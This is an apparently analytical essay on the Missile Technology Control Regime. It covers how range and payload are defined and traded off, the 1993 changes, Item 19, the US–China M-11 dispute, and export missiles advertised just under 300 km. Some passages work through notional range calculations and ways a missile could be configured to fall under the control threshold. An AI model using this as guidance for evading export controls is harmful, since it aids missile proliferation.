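Differences over what to count may also explain why published payloads for one missile, such as the al-Hussein, vary so much. Even an analyst who follows the Annex has to decide whether the casing of a warhead that stays attached to the missile is part of the munition, a removable support or part of the missile's structure.

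The lists also only show which parts of an existing load to weigh, but payload is defined as the total mass that the system "can" carry. A drone may fly with 200 kg of sensors although its wings and mountings could bear 600 kg, so the official needs to know its structural limits as well as the weight of its sensors. Under a general note, the contents of the payload depend on the vehicle's type and configuration, which gives an exporter some room to argue from the configuration he is selling.

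### No prescribed calculation

"Take account of" is the weakest phrase in these provisions because it obliges a government to consider the trade-off without specifying how. The Annex gives no formula, no approved computer model and no list of data that an exporter must supply. The Arms Control Association reported that the members had agreed on methods for calculating range and payload, but they added only conditions for a calculation to the Annex, such as full tanks and zero wind. Each government still has to choose its own method.

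Two governments can therefore reach different answers in good faith. With a 500 kg payload, the notional missile flies 420 km if its specific impulse is 230 seconds but 381 km if it is 222, and Wright used both values for Scud engines. A range difference of this size, about 9 per cent, could decide the category of a missile close to the threshold.

The definitions also describe maximum range and maximum payload separately, while Item 1 concerns the two together. The naval interceptor Li discusses, for example, falls short of Category I by his figures despite its very long maximum range. The definition of range also assumes full tanks, but some drones may be too heavy to take off with full tanks and their maximum payload. The sensible test is how far such a drone could fly with 500 kg aboard and as much fuel as it can then lift, but the Annex does not spell this out.

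Ozga argued in 1994 that the MTCR needed clear guidelines that left little to interpretation, and a way to settle disputes over their meaning. A fixed method for calculating range would make licensing more consistent and prevent an exporter's government from choosing whichever assumptions favoured the sale. But designers could then build to the formula, and a government would find it harder to refuse a missile that met the formula's limit but was clearly more capable in practice. A modest rule would avoid most of that risk by requiring exporters to state the range with exactly 500 kg aboard and provide the data behind it, while leaving governments free to disbelieve the figure.

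### When members added each passage

The capability test is as old as the MTCR. The full *Equipment and Technology Annex* (1987) uses the words "capable of delivering", as does the public summary, which carried a warning from the U.S. Government that only the full text was authoritative. The full text does not define range or payload or explain "capable of", and neither of the two paragraphs in its introduction is about trading range against payload.

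| Edition of the Annex | "Capable of delivering" | Explanation of "capable of" | Instruction on the trade-off | Definitions of range and payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1987 | Yes | No | No | No |
| July 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| June 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The instruction was therefore added after April 1987 and no later than 1 July 1994, the date of the U.S. Government text in which it appears. It is still unclear which edition first contained it. The members adopted changes to the Annex in March 1991 and planned a full revision by the end of that year, according to the statement from their meeting. Another edition, which the U.S. Department of State (1993) supplied for publication, followed on 1 July 1993. The 1994 instruction mentions Item 19, so that wording cannot be older than Item 19. Ozga lists five meetings of technical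 experts between January 1991 and September 1993, but she notes that the members keep the records of their meetings confidential, so their discussions cannot be used to settle the question.

Other changes in the 1994 text suggest that the drafters had the trade-off in mind. Category I includes thrust vector controls, which steer a rocket by redirecting its exhaust. In 1987 governments could treat these as Category II if they were for rockets "with range under 300 km", whatever the payload. By 1994 the exception applied only to rockets that did not exceed "the range/payload capability of Item 1". The 1987 Annex also controlled guidance sets accurate to within 10 km at a range of 300 km. The later text made this 3.33 per cent of the range, so that the same standard applied at every distance. The revision was incomplete, because an exception for guidance sets still depended on a range under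 300 km, with no mention of payload.

The members did not agree on definitions of range and payload until their Warsaw meeting of 24 to 27 September 2002, more than 15 years after they had published the thresholds. The Arms Control Association wrote that the lack of definitions had made it unclear whether the rules covered certain missiles. Before the members agreed on definitions, a government that wanted to approve the export of a cruise missile could choose the altitude at which to calculate its range without contradicting the Annex.

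### From the Annex into national law

The MTCR is not legally binding, so its definitions bind exporters only through national or European law. Some governments copy them closely. South Africa, for example, published the instruction on the trade-off in its official gazette almost word for word.

In the United States, the State Department handles most complete missiles and drones under the arms export regulations. The U.S. Government's 2002 edition of these regulations defined the MTCR Annex to include "any amendments thereto", so the term follows the Annex as it changes. The Commerce Department handles dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and rewrites its own regulations after MTCR meetings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2003) brought in the Warsaw changes on 18 September 2003, almost a year after the members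 had agreed on them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, changed the American definition of payload in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013) and again the next year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). Both rules followed changes to the MTCR Annex. An earlier rule, *Export administration regulations*, had followed the members' meeting of October 2006. That rule replaced the defined term "missile" in several entries with rockets, missiles and drones "capable of a range of at least 300 km", which put the capability test into the entries themselves.

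The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) implements the controls of the MTCR and four other international arrangements. It is binding and applies directly in every EU member state, including Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia, which do not belong to the MTCR. The Commission published this version in November 2025, 20 months after the edition of the MTCR Annex it draws on.

The legal text accounts for the trade-off between range and payload, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's official guidance, *Deemed Exports FAQs*, gives the two Category I thresholds without mentioning it. The guidance puts systems that reach 300 km with less lifting capacity in Category II and treats all other missiles and drones as outside MTCR control. An exporter who read only this answer could conclude that a missile specified at 1,000 kg and 273 km needed no MTCR review, even though the Annex puts it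 in Category I.

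## What changed in 1993?

The MTCR's members made two separate changes in 1993. In January they widened the Guidelines from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction, adding chemical and biological weapons, and set a presumption against exporting any missile intended to deliver them. In July, on the best available evidence, they added complete systems that can reach 300 km only with a payload under 500 kg to the Annex, but in the less strict Category II. Neither change moved the Category I thresholds, so it is wrong to combine the two, as a common summary does, and conclude that every system with a range of 300 km has faced the strictest rule since 1993, whatever its payload.

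### The Guidelines of 1987 and 1993

The U.S. Government issued its first Guidelines on 16 April 1987. The U.S. Government text that replaced them on 7 January 1993 keeps most of the old wording, including the ban on exporting Category I factories and the exclusion of manned aircraft. These are the passages that differ:

| Subject | 16 April 1987 | 7 January 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To limit the risks of nuclear proliferation | To limit the risks of proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
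| Scope | Equipment and technology for missiles above the stated payload and range | The same, plus all unmanned systems capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction |
| Category I exports | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial "regardless of their purpose" |
| Category II exports | Case by case | Case by case, but with a strong presumption of denial if the government judges that the item is for delivering weapons of mass destruction |
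| Missiles outside the Annex | No rule | Strong presumption of denial on the same judgment |
| Assurances from the buyer's government | Needed if an Annex item could contribute to a nuclear delivery system | Needed if an Annex item could contribute to a delivery system for any weapon of mass destruction |

The presumption based on intended use covers "any missiles (whether or not in the Annex)", so a missile's payload and range cannot exempt it. A government has to decide what the missile is for using "all available, persuasive information", weighing the same factors as for items in the Annex. If it concludes that the buyer means to use the missile to deliver weapons of mass destruction, it should presume denial.

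The text does not require proof or specify how confident the government must be. Odessey (1993), in *23 Countries Move Further to Control Missile Exports*, a report for the U.S. Information Agency, wrote that the presumption would apply if the exporter "suspects" such a payload, which is a weaker requirement than "persuasive information."

Ozga describes the change as a restriction on missile sales to any country thought to be developing weapons of mass destruction. The actual wording of the change is narrower, since it concerns how the missile would be used rather than who is buying it. A government could believe that a country had a chemical weapons programme and still approve the sale of a short-range rocket that it thought the country wanted for ordinary artillery. The programme would still be evidence, probably strong evidence, that the rocket was meant to carry chemical weapons.

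The test also covered goods other than missiles only if they were in the Annex, so it did not apply to an unlisted machine tool on its way to a missile factory. Under the MTCR's current Guidelines, members must require a licence for unlisted items if the authorities have told the exporter that the items may be for such delivery systems. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who then decide whether the sale needs a licence.

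### Why the members widened the rules

The founders set the payload threshold at 500 kg, which they took to be the weight of a crude nuclear warhead. A nuclear weapon has a substantial weight because it needs a critical mass, the smallest amount of nuclear material that can sustain a chain reaction. Chemical and biological agents have no comparable minimum, according to *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a handbook chapter on Item 19. A payload threshold therefore cannot separate missiles that can carry these agents from missiles that cannot.

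Some members had recognized this before the 1991 Gulf War. When Australia joined in July 1990, its ministers said it wanted to restrain "a wide range of missiles regardless of the type of warhead carried". At the Tokyo meeting in March 1991, Canada proposed amending the Annex because chemical and biological weapons required different payloads and ranges. The members agreed to expand the Annex and discussed extending the regime's aims to these weapons.

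The Gulf War made the matter urgent. Iraq had fired modified Scuds at American forces and their allies, which Bowen calls a potent sign of the growing threat from regional powers. Japan's deputy foreign minister reminded the Tokyo meeting that the attacks had ended only two weeks earlier. Two years later, in *Controlling Missile Proliferation*, the Australian foreign minister Evans (1993) told the members that Iraq's use of Scuds against population centres had shown the missile to be "a highly intimidatory weapon in itself".

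But the Scud was already in Category I, and so was the al-Hussein if it could carry about 500 kg to 600 km, so the attacks did not show that the payload threshold was too high. Iraq's case did expose a weakness in relying on a list. Bowen reports that the U.S. Commerce Department had no legal authority to stop an export on missile grounds unless the item was in the Annex, and exports to Iraq showed that no list could include everything useful for making a missile.

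Washington had started to address this in December 1990 with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which copied a rule already in force for nuclear goods. American exporters needed a licence for anything going to certain named organizations working on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. They also needed one if they knew, or the government had told them, that an export might go to such a project. The Commerce Department at first opposed the plan because foreign competitors would not face the same rule. After the war, the United States urged other members to adopt similar controls.

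At their Washington meeting in November 1991, the members considered extending the regime to all weapons of mass destruction but refused to lower the range threshold. Some reportedly thought the existing rules were already too restrictive. A lower threshold would have covered many ordinary weapons, while a test of intended use would affect only the sales that worried them. Technical experts drew up criteria for such a test in Rome in April 1992.

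The full membership met in Oslo from 29 June to 2 July 1992 and agreed to amend the Guidelines (MTCR, *6th Plenary Meeting Oslo Norway 29 June 2 July 1992*, 1992). The United States also asked the members to control all exports to known missile projects of concern. According to Ozga, they supported the idea but did not put it in the Guidelines.

Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in a written answer that the members had formally adopted the new text on 7 January 1993 after further technical discussions (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 January 1993 vol 216 c775W*). China had promised the United States in February 1992 that it would follow the regime's guidelines, but it refused to accept the January changes.

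The new text mattered less in the United States than elsewhere because American law already allowed the government to control all such exports. Some American officials expected a "tangible impact" on weapons controls but little change for goods with civilian uses.

### Item 19

Item 19 covers complete rockets and drones that have a maximum range of at least 300 km but fall outside Item 1. It sets no minimum payload. Since Item 1 already covers every system that can carry at least 500 kg that far, Item 19 applies to systems that can reach 300 km only with a lighter payload.

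A small notional rocket illustrates what Item 19 added. It has 450 kg of propellant, an empty mass of 130 kg and the same exhaust speed and losses as the larger notional missile. The simple formula gives it a range of about 310 km with a 100 kg payload but only 27 km with 500 kg. No entry for complete systems in the 1987 Annex covered such a rocket. Item 19 does, because 100 kg of chemical or biological agent could be dangerous at a range of about 310 km.

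A government still decides case by case whether to export such a rocket, and the rocket's range alone creates no presumption against the sale. By Li's figures, the same would apply to the naval interceptor, even though it has a range of about 2,500 km with its own light payload. Because range can be traded for payload, a system that appears to fall under Item 19 may belong in Item 1.

A missile is also usually in Category I if it contains a Category I engine. The July 1994 U.S. Government text of the Annex puts an engine in Category I if it is usable in an Item 1 system and has a total impulse of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. Total impulse is thrust added up over the burn, or roughly the mass of propellant multiplied by the exhaust speed.

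Item 20, which covers parts of Item 19 systems, includes engines from 841,000 newton-seconds up to that limit. At the notional rocket's exhaust speed of 2,256 m/s, the two figures equal about 373 and 488 kg of propellant. The small rocket carries 450 kg, so it stays in Category II. A designer who gave it 600 kg would probably have to show that its engine was of no use in a larger rocket, for example as an upper stage.

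The date of Item 19 is harder to establish than that of the new Guidelines. The summary of the Annex attached to the January 1993 Guidelines does not list Item 19, but the full Annex of 1 July 1994 does. According to Ozga's chronology, the members approved Item 19 at the Washington meeting of 4 to 7 November 1991 but did not put it into effect then. At Canberra in March 1993 they approved Item 20 and set a starting date of 1 July 1993, when both items took effect.

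Odessey's report, dated the day after the Canberra meeting, conflicts with this. It described the lighter systems as an expected addition to the Annex, and an unnamed American official hoped for consensus by the next meeting, in Switzerland at the end of the year. The MTCR's official release, *7th Plenary Meeting Canberra Australia 8 11 March 1993* (1993), mentions neither item.

Ozga's date is still the better supported. The State Department supplied an edition of the Annex dated 1 July 1993 for publication, and her article in the winter 1994 issue of *The Nonproliferation Review* already describes an Annex with 20 items. The Swiss meeting in Interlaken is an unlikely alternative, because the members' statement from it reports no new entry and Hogg told Parliament that the meeting had clarified some listed items (Hansard, *HC Deb 23 March 1994 vol 240 cc289-90W*, 1994). Odessey's source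 may have meant that the members had accepted the entry in principle but were still working on its technical details. No official document from the time confirms either account, so 1 July 1993 is probable but not certain.

The November 1991 revision also introduced the explanation of "capable of", according to Ozga. That explanation, like the capability test itself, therefore predates the 1993 changes.

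### How the rules treat three kinds of system

With both changes in force, the treatment of a complete rocket or drone depends on what it can carry, how far it can go and, outside Category I, what the buyer wants it for:

| What the system can do | Place in the Annex | If judged to be for weapons of mass destruction | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry 500 kg or more to at least 300 km | Item 1, Category I | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial |
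| Reach at least 300 km, but only with less than 500 kg | Item 19, Category II | Strong presumption of denial | Case-by-case decision |
| Reach less than 300 km with any payload | None | Strong presumption of denial | No MTCR rule for the complete system |

The common summary wrongly combines the middle row's range of 300 km "whatever the payload", from Item 19, with the top row's strong presumption of denial, from the Guidelines. If a reconnaissance drone can carry 100 kg of cameras for 1,000 km but cannot lift 500 kg, the exporting government decides case by case, unless it thinks the drone is for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

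Even where both categories carry the same presumption of denial, the rules for Category I are stricter. It is the only category for which the Guidelines limit approvals to "rare occasions" and make the exporting government responsible for how the buyer uses the item. In practice the difference may be small, since a government that has concluded that a rocket is for chemical weapons is unlikely to approve the sale.

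For Category I, the January text made the buyer's intention matter less, because it added the words "regardless of their purpose". Bowen therefore overstates the change when he writes that the regime's focus became the buyer's intention, regardless of range and payload. His description fits only the bottom two rows of the table.

### Capability and intent compared

An official can calculate a missile's capability from its masses, engine performance and structure. Another government with the same data and assumptions should get the same answer, and neither has to accuse the buyer of anything. The result also remains valid after delivery, whereas a new government or a war can change the buyer's intentions.

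The drawback of a capability test is that it also covers systems with peaceful uses, as in the dispute over Russian rocket engines for India. Glavkosmos, a Russian space agency, had agreed to sell the Indian Space Research Organisation engines that burn very cold liquefied propellant, and the technology to make them. Russian and Indian officials insisted that the engines were unsuitable for military use, and according to Glavkosmos's chairman, both countries called for an international inspection. The United States did not take up the proposal, though it sent its own team to Russia. In May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on both organizations. U. R. Rao, the Indian organization's chairman, called the MTCR's rules arbitrary and complained that the 500 kg and 300 km thresholds covered satellite launchers. In July 1993 Russia agreed to deliver finished engines but withhold the manufacturing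 technology.

India would have had a much stronger case if purpose had been decisive. But whatever India intended when it signed the contract, it could have learned to build large rocket engines for satellites and later used that knowledge for missiles. This is the argument for ignoring purpose in Category I, and it is strongest for manufacturing technology, which an exporter cannot take back.

The intended-use test lets governments allow harmless sales and stop a dangerous one at any range or payload. But it depends on information that the buyer has strong reason to hide. The members exchange intelligence at their meetings, but each reaches its own judgment, and a government may be unable to show an exporter the secret evidence behind a refusal. A government can also miss a sale if its law does not require a licence for a small rocket outside the Annex.

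James LeMunyon, a former Commerce Department official, told Odessey that the US government wanted to know whether other members would treat an application the same way it did. "The biggest challenge is improving coordination," he said. The intended-use test makes coordination harder because governments that agree on what a rocket can do may still disagree about how the buyer intends to use it.

American officials were also divided over how far to rely on intent. Ozga reports that in August 1993 the State Department wanted to turn the MTCR into an "intent-based agreement" resembling the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The idea accompanied a plan to ease exports of space technology to members. Several senators objected that new members could then sell ballistic missile technology as peaceful space equipment. President Clinton's September policy allowed space technology exports to members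 for peaceful launch programmes case by case, but the Category I thresholds remained.

Ozga doubted that the regime could do much about smaller missiles, and listed among its shortcomings that "smaller systems are regularly traded on world markets". The intended-use test let that trade continue and left officials to pick out the few dangerous sales among many ordinary ones. Odessey's American source acknowledged the same tension over the Annex, where members wanted standards strict enough to be useful without hindering legitimate trade.

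The controls were also limited because a buyer refused by an MTCR member might still find another seller. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* lists 23 countries whose companies made the kind of systems covered by Item 19. They include China, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, none of which has joined the MTCR.

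## How did the United States and China settle their dispute over the M-11 missile?

The United States and China settled the meaning of the rule in October 1994, after arguing over the M-11, a Chinese ballistic missile with an advertised range of 280 km. China agreed to judge a missile by what it was "inherently capable" of doing, and the United States agreed to lift sanctions on Chinese organizations. The agreement did not settle whether China had already delivered complete M-11s to Pakistan. The American government took until 2000 to conclude that it had, and Chinese companies kept supplying Pakistan with missile parts after that.

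### A missile advertised at 280 km

China developed two ballistic missiles for export in the 1980s. Bowen gives the M-9 a range of 600 km, well over the MTCR's threshold, and the M-11 a range of 280 km, just under it. The M-11 burns solid fuel and is fully mobile. China revealed it in 1988 and reportedly flew it successfully in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's 1996 report *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

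Published figures for the M-11's range differ. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) gives a range of 280 km with an 800 kg payload. An American newspaper report from April 1991 gave about 290 km. Another published figure is 300 km with 800 kg. If that is correct, the M-11 falls in Category I even with its full 800 kg payload.

By Wolfsthal's account, China consistently maintained that the M-11, with a range of 280 km, fell below a 300 km threshold. The United States replied that the missile would fly more than 300 km with a payload of 500 kg instead of 800 kg. The physics strongly supports the American claim, because the M-11 needs only 20 km of extra range and the same 300 kg reduction adds 98 km to the range of the notional missile.

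China's case was stronger on the text, because the Annex did not yet define range or payload, so a government could claim that a missile's range was the distance it flew with the warhead its designers had chosen. But Category I already covered missiles "capable of delivering" 500 kg to 300 km, and the Chinese reading gave those words little effect. Under the Chinese reading, a maker could have taken many missiles out of Category I by specifying a heavier warhead.

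Whether the M-11 counted as a Category I missile also determined whether Washington could punish sales of its parts. American law required sanctions on foreigners who knowingly traded in Annex items that contributed to a Category I missile in a country outside the regime, according to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994). If the M-11 was below the threshold, a Chinese company could sell Pakistan guidance units for it without triggering that law, even though the Annex listed them.

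### The first sanctions and the first pledge

In April 1991, reports appeared that China was selling M-11s to Pakistan. American intelligence had seen launch vehicles for the missile there, and China might also have delivered dummy missiles for training. Pakistan was a particularly worrying customer. President George H. W. Bush had suspended aid to Pakistan in October 1990 because he could no longer certify that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device.

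In June 1991 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies, one that launched satellites and another that marketed missiles abroad. The sanctions blocked export licences for missile technology, fast computers and satellites that China was to launch. The satellites gave Washington some leverage, since China earned money and prestige from launching them.

James Baker, the secretary of state, went to Beijing that November. He told reporters that China intended to observe the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters" and that the Americans understood this to apply to the M-9 and M-11. No Chinese official appeared with him, and a foreign ministry spokesman said only that China "may consider observing" the rules. The Americans asked for a written commitment, and Qian Qichen, the Chinese foreign minister, sent a letter on 1 February 1992. The letter was still secret when the Congressional Research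 Service described it four years later.

In a public statement three weeks after the letter, China promised to follow the existing regime once the United States had "effectively" lifted the sanctions, but it did not name any missile. When Washington waived the sanctions on 23 March 1992, it had China's promise to obey the rule but no public acknowledgement from China that the rule covered the M-11. Wolfsthal argues that when China made the promise, it knew how the Americans interpreted the rule. That is a good reason to doubt China's sincerity, but it doesn't show that China had accepted the American interpretation.

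### The second sanctions

In September 1992 Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China said the sale broke a 1982 American commitment to reduce arms sales to the island, and it suspended its part in Middle East arms control talks. By early December, American analysts had reportedly seen perhaps two dozen M-11s in Pakistan.

Wolfsthal suggests that China may have shipped M-11 components to pressure Washington over the F-16s. But according to a September 1994 press report, Pakistan signed the contract for M-11s and launchers in 1988 and paid $83 million in late 1992, when components arrived. China had therefore agreed to the sale long before the F-16 decision, though it may have timed the delivery in response.

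Some American officials argued that China might not have broken the guidelines if it had modified the missiles. That depends on the modification. A smaller motor could bring a missile below the threshold, but a heavier warhead could not, because the buyer could replace it with a lighter one.

On 24 August 1993 the Clinton administration found that China had shipped equipment related to the M-11, but did not find that it had shipped complete missiles. It imposed two years of sanctions on 11 Chinese organizations and Pakistan's defence ministry. A finding that complete missiles had arrived would have required harsher penalties. China threatened to abandon its MTCR pledge, while the American satellite makers Hughes and Martin Marietta lobbied for an exemption for their products. The administration said within days that it was ready to negotiate, but talks did not begin until September 1994.

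### The wording of October 1994

Qian and Warren Christopher, President Clinton's secretary of state, signed a joint statement on missile proliferation in Washington on 4 October 1994. *The US and China* (1994) includes the text and both men's remarks. The United States agreed to take the steps needed to lift the sanctions of August 1993. China would then stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles with the MTCR's "primary parameters". The statement defined these as missiles "inherently capable of reaching" at least 300 km with a payload of at least 500 kg.

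The statement does not define "inherently capable", and the Americans gave two interpretations of the phrase. The State Department said the ban covered any missile that could generate enough energy to carry 500 kg to 300 km, "regardless of its demonstrated or advertized combination of range and payload".

Christopher told reporters that the ban covered any missile with the inherent capability "to be modified to meet the MTCR thresholds". Taken literally, this is much broader. It might cover even a missile that needed rebuilding, like the Scuds whose tanks Iraq lengthened to get more range. The State Department's version fits the signed text better, because the text describes what a missile can do and does not mention modification.

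In one respect, China promised more than the MTCR requires of its members. The Guidelines set only a strong presumption of denial, while China accepted a ban on exporting these missiles to any country. Christopher also called the ban "global and verifiable", but the statement does not provide for inspections, data exchange or any other means of verification. In a companion statement on nuclear material, which they signed the same day, the two men did call for an "effectively verifiable" convention.

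Qian's remarks mentioned neither inherent capability nor the M-11. He described the agreement as reaffirming the commitment China had made in March 1992. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the joint statement made the MTCR's coverage of the M-11 official policy in both countries. Wolfsthal was more cautious, pointing out that Chinese officials never said the MTCR covered the missile and that American officials privately worried about the omission. The Congressional Research Service's reading of the statement is more convincing, because a missile that carries 800 kg to 280 km can almost certainly carry 500 kg past 300 km. But Wolfsthal was right that China could accept the definition and still dispute the missile's performance figures.

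### What China did not accept

The ban applied to a single kind of system, as a comparison with the MTCR's rules shows:

| Export | MTCR rule | Specific pledge of October 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kg to 300 km | Strong presumption of denial | Complete ban |
| Space launchers, large drones and air-launched missiles with the same capability | Strong presumption of denial | Not mentioned |
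| Category I rocket stages, engines and guidance sets | Strong presumption of denial | Not mentioned |
| Factories for Category I items | Complete ban | Not mentioned |
| Category II parts and materials | Case-by-case decision | Not mentioned |
| Any missile judged to be for weapons of mass destruction | Strong presumption of denial | Not mentioned |

In *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*, a report for the U.S. Information Agency, Scherr (1994) wrote that the ban covered missiles "and their components". The signed text does not mention components. The omission was a large gap, because both rounds of American sanctions had been about components and technology.

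China also reaffirmed its commitment to the MTCR's "Guidelines and parameters", but it meant the earlier version of the Guidelines, as it had not accepted the version of January 1993. The 1993 text included an intended-use test that would have made the M-11's exact range much less important. According to a 1996 press report, most American intelligence agencies thought Pakistan had probably built nuclear warheads small enough for the missile. On that assessment, a government following the 1993 Guidelines would have had grounds to refuse the sale even if the M-11 could not reach 300 km.

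It is less clear whether China had committed to the Annex. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015) cites a 1996 State Department fact sheet that described a Chinese commitment to the "Guidelines and Annex". But a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the State Department had told Congress that China had agreed to the Guidelines but not the Annex. A government that promises to follow only the Guidelines can decide for itself which parts and materials to control.

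The agreement also did not make China a member of the regime or an "adherent", the American legal term for a non-member that formally follows its rules. According to Ozga, the United States had recognized a country as an adherent only after reaching a bilateral accord with it, and American sanctions law applied when countries outside the regime traded controlled goods with each other. Washington could therefore still impose sanctions for later Chinese sales.

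One reason China gave for staying outside the MTCR was that the founders had not invited it to help write the rules. The scholar Yanping Chen argued that China's participation would have prevented the dispute over definitions. Wolfsthal doubted this because several other countries had joined later and complied. He thought the two governments feared different weapons. China worried more about advanced fighters, which the MTCR exempts, than about ballistic missiles, and it was angry that the United States sold fighters while condemning missile sales. Wolfsthal called the American position a double standard and proposed that China explicitly accept that the rules covered the M-11 in exchange for US limits on aircraft sales to the region.

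### The missing proof of delivery

The waiver took effect on 1 November 1994, though the sanctions on Pakistan remained. In July 1995 *The Washington Post* reported that most of the American intelligence community believed more than 30 M-11s were in crates at Sargodha, a Pakistani air base. The evidence included intercepted communications, human sources and satellite photographs of the crates, but no photograph showed a missile outside its crate. China and Pakistan denied any transfer.

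China had now accepted in writing the American reading that a complete M-11 was a Category I missile, but Washington still had to establish what was in the crates. A confirmed transfer would have triggered the harsher sanctions, and the Congressional Research Service took the leaks to the press as a sign of deep divisions within the government over whether to impose them. The slow finding may therefore reflect reluctance to impose the sanctions as well as weak evidence.

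In 2000, the Clinton administration determined that Chinese organizations had transferred complete M-11s to Pakistan. Kan notes that reaching this conclusion took eight years and that the administration then waived the sanctions in return for another pledge.

### From missiles to parts

Agreeing on the definition may have discouraged China from exporting complete missiles later, but there is little proof of this. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* states that China no longer sells complete missile systems. However, press reports suggest that the M-11s probably reached Pakistan in late 1992, before China accepted the definition, so Pakistan may not have needed more. The threat of sanctions and the value of satellite launches also gave China reasons for restraint.

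Trade in parts and technology continued. In June 1995 a press report said that the CIA had found deliveries of M-11 parts to Pakistan within the previous three months. Another report, in August 1996, described a factory being built near Rawalpindi with Chinese blueprints and equipment. American agencies disagreed over whether it would make major components or complete copies of the M-11. China called the report "entirely groundless". If the report was accurate, China was helping Pakistan make missiles that China had promised not to sell, but this help did not break the specific ban of 1994.

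At a summit in 1997 the two governments agreed to build on the 1994 statement, according to the text published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. On 21 November 2000 China addressed the gap more directly by promising not to help any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It also promised to publish a list of controlled goods. The Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* reports that Chinese licensing officials would consider the end user and whether an item might go into such a missile, and would look carefully at unlisted goods too. Less than an hour after the announcement, the State Department said it would resume reviewing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets.

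The new pledge did not end the trade either. *The Washington Times* reported that a Chinese company had sent 12 shipments of components to two Pakistani missile programmes in early 2001. That September the United States sanctioned China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for supplying Category II items to Pakistan. China published its export regulations and control list on 25 August 2002, two months before a summit between the American and Chinese presidents. China modelled the list on the MTCR's, and in 2003 the Chinese government described the two lists as almost the same.

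The list gave Chinese officials a legal basis for stopping sales of parts that the 1994 statement had not covered. China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members rejected its application because Chinese organizations were still supplying sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea. An American intelligence report covering 2011 still found Chinese suppliers, which it called "primarily private", selling missile-related goods to Pakistan. By then the question was how well China enforced its own controls, which had little to do with how a missile's range was defined.

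## Why are so many export missiles advertised at just under 300 km?

Makers advertise missiles at 280 or 290 km because a complete missile that cannot reach 300 km with any payload is outside the MTCR Annex. China's M-11, advertised at 280 km, was an early example, and makers in Russia, India, Turkey and Western Europe have sold or offered others. Some of these missiles may really have the shorter range, while others can fly farther than advertised, and there is often little evidence to tell which is which.

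### Seven missiles near the threshold

The Iskander-E figures below come from *ISKANDER-E Tactical Ballistic Missile System*, a catalogue page from Russia's state arms exporter, Rosoboronexport. Figures for the version Russia keeps come from *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)*, a profile by the think tank CSIS. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) modelled a similar North Korean missile. The defence publisher Janes gives the warhead weight and an estimated range for the BrahMos, an Indo-Russian cruise missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), by the analyst Jeffrey Lewis, covers the Black Shaheen, which France and Britain sold to the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese and Turkish entries are published specifications that have not been independently checked, so they deserve more caution. A dash marks a missing figure.

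| Export missile | Stated payload | Stated range | Range of the domestic version | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iskander-E (Russia) | 480 kg | 280 km | 400–500 km | About 450 km with 500 kg for the similar North Korean missile, by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies |
| BrahMos (India and Russia) | 200–300 kg | 290 km | 450 km in a 2017 test, possibly 900 km since | 450–500 km for the extended-range version, by Janes |
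| Black Shaheen (France and Britain) | – | Under 300 km at sea level | About 500 km | About 400 km, by US Air Force intelligence |
| CX-1 (China) | 260 kg | 280 km | No domestic version known | – |
| C-602 (China) | 300 kg | 280 km | 400 km with 210 kg | – |
| CM-602G (China) | 480 kg | 290 km | 400 km with 210 kg | – |
| Khan (Turkey) | 470 kg | 280 km | 280 km | – |

The stated payloads vary by a factor of about two, while the stated ranges are almost identical. Engineering alone is unlikely to produce that pattern in ballistic and cruise missiles of such different sizes, so the 300 km threshold is the obvious explanation. The pattern could arise because designers build to the limit or because sellers misstate the range, so it doesn't show that anyone is cheating.

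Several of these missiles carry much less than 500 kg, so they could fly well past 300 km and still avoid Category I, as long as they could not carry 500 kg. Their makers probably stay below 300 km anyway because it keeps the missile out of Item 19 and its case-by-case review, and avoids an argument over how much the missile could carry.

### Hardware limits, software limits and labels

A low range figure may reflect the hardware, a restriction on how the buyer uses it, or only the maker's choice of what to print. The notional ballistic missile, which flies 420 km with 500 kg when its tanks hold 4,000 kg of propellant, shows how differently the Annex treats these cases:

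| Reason for the low figure | Example | What the buyer must do to fly farther | Range with 500 kg under the Annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller tanks | Tanks that hold only 3,200 kg | Rebuild the missile | 290 km |
| Reduced fuel load | 3,200 kg of propellant in the original tanks | Fill the tanks | 420 km |
| Software limit | Guidance rejects targets beyond 290 km | Change the software | 420 km, on the better reading |
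| Label only | Brochure gives the range with 1,000 kg | Fit a lighter warhead | 420 km |

Only the hardware limit clearly counts under the Annex. Its definition of range assumes full tanks, so a manufacturer can bring the missile under the threshold by fitting smaller tanks, but not by part-filling the original ones. A weaker motor would also work. With its original tanks and a 500 kg payload, the notional missile would fall just short of 300 km if its specific impulse were 203 seconds instead of 230.

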